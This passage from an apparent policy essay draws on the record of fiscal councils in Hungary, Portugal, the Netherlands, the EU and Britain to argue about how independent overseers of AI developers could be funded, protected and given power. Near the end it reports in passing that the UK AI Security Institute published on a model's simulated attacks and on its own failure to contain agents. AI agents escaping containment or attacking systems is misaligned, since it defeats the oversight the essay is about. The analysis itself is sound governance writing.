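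Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would have developers pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that determine who passes. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

This division seems sensible, though the tools also need protection from the companies that pay for them. If the shared software measured refusals well but theft of the weights badly, evaluators might neglect theft because they had no easy way to test for it.

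| Who pays | Who would choose the assessor | What could still sway the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The hope of another contract, and any other business between the two |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers acting together to shrink the fund or weaken its criteria |
| Taxpayers | A public agency | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Donors | The assessor and the developer, by agreement | The donors' aims and investments, and the assessor's need for access |
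| An insurer | The insurer | The wish to keep the developer as a customer, and a limit on what the insurer can lose |

Funding alone does not produce qualified evaluators, however it is arranged. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers for evaluators and scholarships in return for a period of service, as American intelligence agencies offer. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that would keep evaluation from becoming a route to a job at a frontier developer. Without such rules, Larkfield could still influence an evaluator whose fee it did not control, through the prospect of a much better salary.

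## Power to decide or power to publish: the record of fiscal councils

Larkfield can ignore an overseer's report even if the evaluators are honest and paid from a protected fund. The power to block a release would solve that problem, but an overseer that blocks releases makes enemies, some of whom may be able to abolish it. Fiscal councils, the independent bodies that assess government budgets, have faced both problems.

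Fiscal councils offer no clear test of the trustee model, because none has been a full trustee. Tesche (2019), in *On the Legitimacy of Fiscal Councils in the European Union*, notes that no council sets fiscal policy in place of a government, though a few have had some of a trustee's features. Hungary has had two such councils, and both ended badly.

### Hungary's two councils

Hungary's debts and deficits rose through the early 2000s until the country needed help from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. In 2008, its parliament created a fiscal council. The members of parliament decided against giving it binding powers, but its mandate was unusually wide. It made its own forecasts and estimated the cost of each proposal before parliament debated it. It also monitored three rules:

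- No new law could add to the deficit in the current year or the next.
- Spending, apart from interest on the debt, could grow only up to a cap.
- Government debt, adjusted for inflation, had to stay below a limit.

During the debate on the 2010 budget, the council checked many amendments from individual members against the first rule. Shortly after the 2010 election, members of the ruling party, Fidesz, proposed deep cuts to the council's budget and later disbanded it. Tesche concludes that the council "fell prey to its own success" and that a less powerful one might have survived with smaller cuts.

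He may be right, but this council could only publish. Its abolition shows that a government can remove a body that scrutinizes it too well, whether or not that body can block anything, though Fidesz might also have removed a less outspoken council. In Mainly Macro's *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), Wren-Lewis recalls that the abolition first alerted him to a wider problem. By 2012, that problem included protests over the constitution and concerns about control of the media.

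Hungary then created a council that was closer to a real trustee. Under the new constitution of 2011, parliament could not adopt a budget without the council's consent. The council could refuse if the budget broke the constitution's debt rule, which requires debt to fall as a share of annual output while it exceeds 50 percent. The council's three members were the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair appointed by the president. According to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*, the auditor served for 12 years and the other two for six. Tesche describes the council as part-time and unpaid, but on paper it had far more power than the one it replaced.

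It never used that power, as Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026) reports. One reason may be that a government could pass the debt rule with a hopeful forecast. The rule depends on

next year's debt ratio = (old debt + new borrowing) / next year's output

Suppose a country has an output of 100 and a debt of 75. Its government plans to borrow 4 and expects output to reach 107, which would lower the ratio of debt to output to 73.8 percent, so the council consents to the budget. If the government then borrows 8 and output reaches only 105, the ratio rises to 79 percent.

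Something similar seems to have happened with Hungary's budget for 2026. Parliament passed it with a planned deficit of 3.7 percent of output. After a change of government, the new finance minister, András Kármán, said the deficit had been heading for 8.3 percent (Népszava, *Gigahiányról, euróbevezetésről is beszélt Kármán András*). The old budget assumed growth of 4.1 percent, but he expected 2 percent. He also said his ministry had found hidden, unfunded items worth 1.4 percent of output. New ministers often blame their predecessors, but the council has since warned that debt could reach 77.5 percent of output by the end of 2026, 2.9 points above the level expected for 2025 (Portfolio, *Rábólintott a Költségvetési Tanács a 2026-os büdzsé módosítására, de komoly kockázatokra figyelmeztet*, 2026).

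The council did have some influence as an adviser. The Fiscal Council's *Resolution No 5 on the final vote of the budget bill* (2025) records that the government accepted the council's proposal for larger reserves in the 2026 budget. Its *Resolution No 4 on the draft budget bill of 2026* notes that the council had consented to an earlier budget despite warning that a reserve was low for the risks involved. The veto may also have encouraged governments to plan for falling debt, but it didn't make them keep to the plan.

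In August 2026, the new government abolished the veto. It argued that an elected parliament is responsible for the budget and shouldn't need the consent of a body that voters didn't elect. Infostart's *Eltörlik a Költségvetési Tanács vétójogát* (2026) reports that a state secretary, Nikoletta Boda, told parliament that even the council's chair considered the veto an empty formality. Fidesz, now in opposition, replied that without the veto the government could adopt budgets that increase the debt.

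The same reform also strengthened the council by giving it its own line in parliament's budget, so it no longer has to negotiate with parliament's administrative office for money. From 2027, the government must also submit its budget in October instead of the spring, when the coming year is harder to forecast. In October 2026, the council pointed out that a reserve listed at one million forints (a few thousand dollars) in the next budget had no upper limit, and asked the government to tell parliament how it planned to use the money. Nobody knows yet whether the government will listen to this council more than the previous government listened to the council that had a veto.

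An AI trustee could end up like the second Hungarian council if its only power were to forbid a launch. Refusing a whole budget is so drastic that a council may never feel sure enough to do it, and blocking a product worth billions might seem just as drastic. A trustee that could also attach conditions or allow a limited release would be able to act when it was worried but not certain.

### Councils that rely on other people

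Portugal's council has no veto, but it started with more political support than either of Hungary's councils. In 2010, the Socialist government and the largest opposition party, the Social Democrats, agreed that the country should have one. An independent working group drafted its statutes, and the council began work in 2012. Its eight tasks include judging the government's overall fiscal strategy and its compliance with particular rules.

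The law protects the budget of Portugal's fiscal council, which was €2.53 million in 2014, from changes except in "exceptional circumstances". The council is supposed to have access to all the information it needs. It publishes every report and sends copies to the president, the government, parliament, the Court of Auditors and the central bank. When the rating agency Moody's raised Portugal's credit rating in 2014, it referred extensively to the council's assessments, which is the kind of influence an orchestrator hopes to have. But international lenders had arrived soon after the two parties made their agreement, so Portugal's recovery can't be attributed to the council alone.

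The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, shows how much a council can do with little legal power. Before an election, parties submit their economic proposals and the CPB works out what each would cost and who would pay. No law requires parties to take part, but Tesche reported in 2019 that all of them did, because withdrawing shortly before an election would damage their reputation.

This depends on voters treating a missing calculation as a bad sign. A party whose supporters distrust experts can opt out without losing many votes. Larkfield could similarly refuse a voluntary test that all its rivals had accepted, if its customers cared more about price than about testing.

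The European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission on the EU's budget rules, is less independent. It relies on the Commission for money, staff and information, and the Commission has a say in choosing its members. The Commission set up the board in 2015 by a decision that member states could not veto. The Dutch finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, had wanted a separate institution, and his German counterpart, Wolfgang Schäuble, had wanted to give such an institution every task that required the Commission to judge impartially.

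Tesche argues that the Commission designed the board this way to discourage member states from giving its powers to a body it didn't control. AI developers could have a similar motive for setting up a weak overseer, since its existence would make a strong one seem unnecessary. That doesn't prove any particular developer has acted for this reason, but the possibility is a reason to check who wrote an overseer's mandate.

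### Comply or explain

A "comply or explain" rule, which falls between an order and a recommendation, requires a government to follow the council's advice or give its reasons for not doing so. The heads of the EU's institutions recommended such a rule for the Commission when they proposed the European Fiscal Board, and some national councils have one. According to Tesche, governments find ways to avoid giving a meaningful explanation.

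Larkfield could do the same. Its auditors recommended that it set a passing score before the next test instead of deciding afterwards what "reliably" means. Larkfield could reply that it takes safety very seriously and has full confidence in its release committee. That reply would satisfy a rule that requires only an explanation, but it would give readers no reason to think a passing score is a bad idea.

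A better rule would require Larkfield to answer each recommendation separately, give evidence for any refusal and publish the reply before the launch. The overseer could then publish its opinion of the reply. Larkfield would remain free to launch, but customers and legislators could see whether it had good reasons for refusing a recommendation.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has broader responsibilities than any other fiscal council in the OECD, according to *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026). It makes the official forecasts, scrutinizes the cost of government policies and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. It cannot stop a budget, and the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, may reject its forecasts and base policy on other assumptions.

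In September 2022, the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, avoided the judgment of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on his "mini-budget", a large package of tax cuts, by not asking for a forecast, although the OBR had told him it was ready to produce one. In response, Parliament protected the OBR's power to publish but didn't give it a veto. According to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, the law has provided since October 2024 for an OBR assessment of any "fiscally significant" measure, except temporary emergency measures, even if the chancellor doesn't request one.

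The OBR caused its next crisis on 26 November 2025, when a "technical misconfiguration" on its website, as its *Annual report* calls it, let outsiders open its forecast before the chancellor had delivered her budget speech. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The Independent's *OBR has ‘earned people’s trust’ despite budget leak, says former chairman* reports that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, suggested that his party might scrap the OBR if it won an election, while the Conservatives promised to protect it.

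On 12 December, the House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR's performance, independence and place in the system. The committee's report, *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), notes that critics had attacked the office's forecasts and supposed power before the leak. The committee received 27 written submissions and questioned academics, think tanks, former OBR chairs, foreign experts and a minister. Meanwhile, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a new chair, Jonathan Haskel. The committee approved the nomination in July 2026.

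The Treasury Committee's inquiry ended well for the OBR. *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), published on 23 September, rejected calls for fundamental reform and found that people often made them because they wanted to spend more. It recommended adding a ten-year forecast, which might show the benefits of investments that take longer than five years to pay off. The government would still measure itself against the five-year forecast. In October, the OBR published its usual forecast.

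The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, denied that the OBR has a "stranglehold" on ministers. She blamed chancellors for leaving themselves very little room for error. Suppose a rule requires a budget surplus and a chancellor plans for one of £10 billion. If the OBR then lowers its forecast by £12 billion, the chancellor must raise taxes, cut spending or break the rule. A chancellor who had planned for a surplus of £40 billion could have ignored the change.

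An adviser's figures can therefore have almost the force of an order if a government has promised to act on them. A developer could give an outside tester the same kind of influence. Larkfield, for example, might commit in its safety framework to adding safeguards whenever a public laboratory, using its own test, finds that a model helps novices with dangerous biology. The laboratory could then affect Larkfield's decisions without any legal power over the company.

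Larkfield could still rewrite the framework, just as successive chancellors have rewritten their fiscal rules. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee warns in *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* that repeated changes have damaged the rules' credibility. It also describes a flaw in a British rule under which debt must be falling by the third year of the forecast. Because the third year keeps moving, a government can meet the rule every time by promising future restraint, without ever reducing its debt. A developer could exploit the same flaw by always planning to have adequate safeguards by the model after next.

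### Whether councils improve public finances

The cases show that people sometimes listen to fiscal councils, but not how much difference this makes. In 2019, Tesche judged the evidence on the councils' effects inconclusive, citing work from Debrun and Kumar's 2007 study onwards. Debrun and Kumar warned that a council without real independence could act as a "smokescreen". Research by Beetsma and Debrun suggests that a credible council can help by informing voters.

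If councils work through voters, a lower deficit is a poor measure of their success, because voters might understand the deficit and still want it. A good council may also argue for more spending. Sweden's council, for example, criticized a government that regularly ran surpluses for sticking to a spending ceiling regardless of the state of the economy.

The accuracy of forecasts is easier to measure. The Institute for Government reports that the OBR's errors have been smaller on average than the Treasury's were in the decade before 2010. That decade ended with a financial crisis, so the Treasury had the harder job for at least part of it. The OBR has also persistently overestimated productivity growth, and it lowered those forecasts in 2017 and again in 2025. Independent economists don't have a politician's reason to be optimistic, but they can still be too optimistic.

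Curtice and colleagues at the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, draw on three studies published between 2019 and 2025. They report that effective fiscal rules monitored by an independent council improve compliance with the rules and reduce the interest rate a government pays by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. For Britain's public debt of roughly £3.1 trillion, that rate reduction implies a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

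This is the estimated effect of good rules and a council together, so it doesn't show what the OBR is worth alone. The calculation also applies the difference in interest rates to the whole debt, but if Britain abolished its rules and its council, the cost would build up gradually as the government replaced maturing loans at the higher rate.

Researchers face a more basic difficulty, because disciplined governments are probably more willing to create councils. Imagine ten careful governments that can borrow at 3 percent and ten careless ones that pay 5 percent. Eight of the careful governments set up a council, and so do two of the careless ones. The average interest rate is then

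- (8 × 3 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 3.4 percent in the countries with a council
- (2 × 3 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 4.6 percent in the countries without one

The gap is 1.2 percentage points, the lower end of the published estimate, although the councils in this example do nothing at all.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past. That accounts for lasting differences between careful and careless countries, but not for other changes that happen around the time a council is created, such as the arrival of international lenders in Portugal. The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Hungary created its first council after years of rising debt, when investors had good reason to charge it more to borrow.

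EU law partly solves the problem. Since 2013, member states have had to set up a council, so having one is weaker evidence of a government's character. But the law left them plenty of freedom over its design, and a careless government could choose a weak one. Overall, good rules and a competent council probably help, but how much the council itself contributes is very uncertain.

### Legal protection for an overseer

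The OBR's legal rights helped it survive a leak, a resignation and a threat of abolition within a few months. A government can close it only by passing an act of Parliament. Members of its governing committee usually serve five years, and the Treasury Committee can veto both their appointment and their dismissal. The OBR has a statutory right to see any government information it reasonably needs and can demand an explanation of it. It must also publish its forecasts by law.

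A determined majority can override these protections. Hungary's parliament removed its first council even though it had created it by law, and later removed the second council's veto from the constitution. But a government that has to change a statute must at least argue for the change in public.

The OBR's weak point is its funding, which it has to negotiate from within the allocation of the Treasury, whose policies it assesses. Curtice and colleagues count the OBR among only five OECD councils whose budgets get no special treatment. They think its small budget and broad duties are part of the background to the leak, and would like Parliament to set its budget. The Belgian and Dutch councils that also produce official forecasts have about two and three times as many staff, respectively.

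The table compares the OBR's protections with those of the two main government bodies that test frontier AI models.

| Protection | OBR | UK AI Security Institute | American testing center (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own duties in an act of Parliament | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Leaders' jobs | Usually five-year terms; MPs can veto appointments and dismissals | No statutory protection | No statutory protection |
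| Budget | Negotiated within the Treasury's allocation | No protected budget of its own | No protected budget of its own |
| Information | Legal right to government information | Developers' consent | Developers' consent |
| Publication | Legal duty to publish | Publishes findings, but no law guarantees it | Has reportedly stopped publishing its research |
| Duty to respond | The chancellor may reject its forecasts | None for developers | None for developers |

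Both institutes lack nearly everything that has protected the OBR, and their governments have already changed them easily. In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left the same month, soon after a new president took office. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned that institute into CAISI and also gave it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Its name had changed again by November 2026.

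Some of these changes may have been sensible, since concentrating on severe risks lets a small staff do fewer things well. But protecting an industry's interests abroad is hard to reconcile with testing its products at home, and an institute without a statute has little defense if ministers want it to do more to protect the industry abroad and less testing.

The British institute has so far made good use of its freedom to publish, reporting both GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and its own failure to contain agents. The OBR's website error shows how quickly an embarrassing accident can become an argument for abolition, and no act of Parliament would slow an attempt to abolish the institute.

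The institute also depends on access it can't demand. The OBR could prepare a forecast in September 2022 even though the chancellor didn't want one, because it already had much of the information. If Larkfield refused to share a model before release, the institute would have nothing to test. A right of access would be harder to write than the OBR's right to see government papers, because it would have to cover private companies. In the United States, Congress would also need to protect publication, or officials could use a right of access to examine Larkfield's model and then withhold the result.
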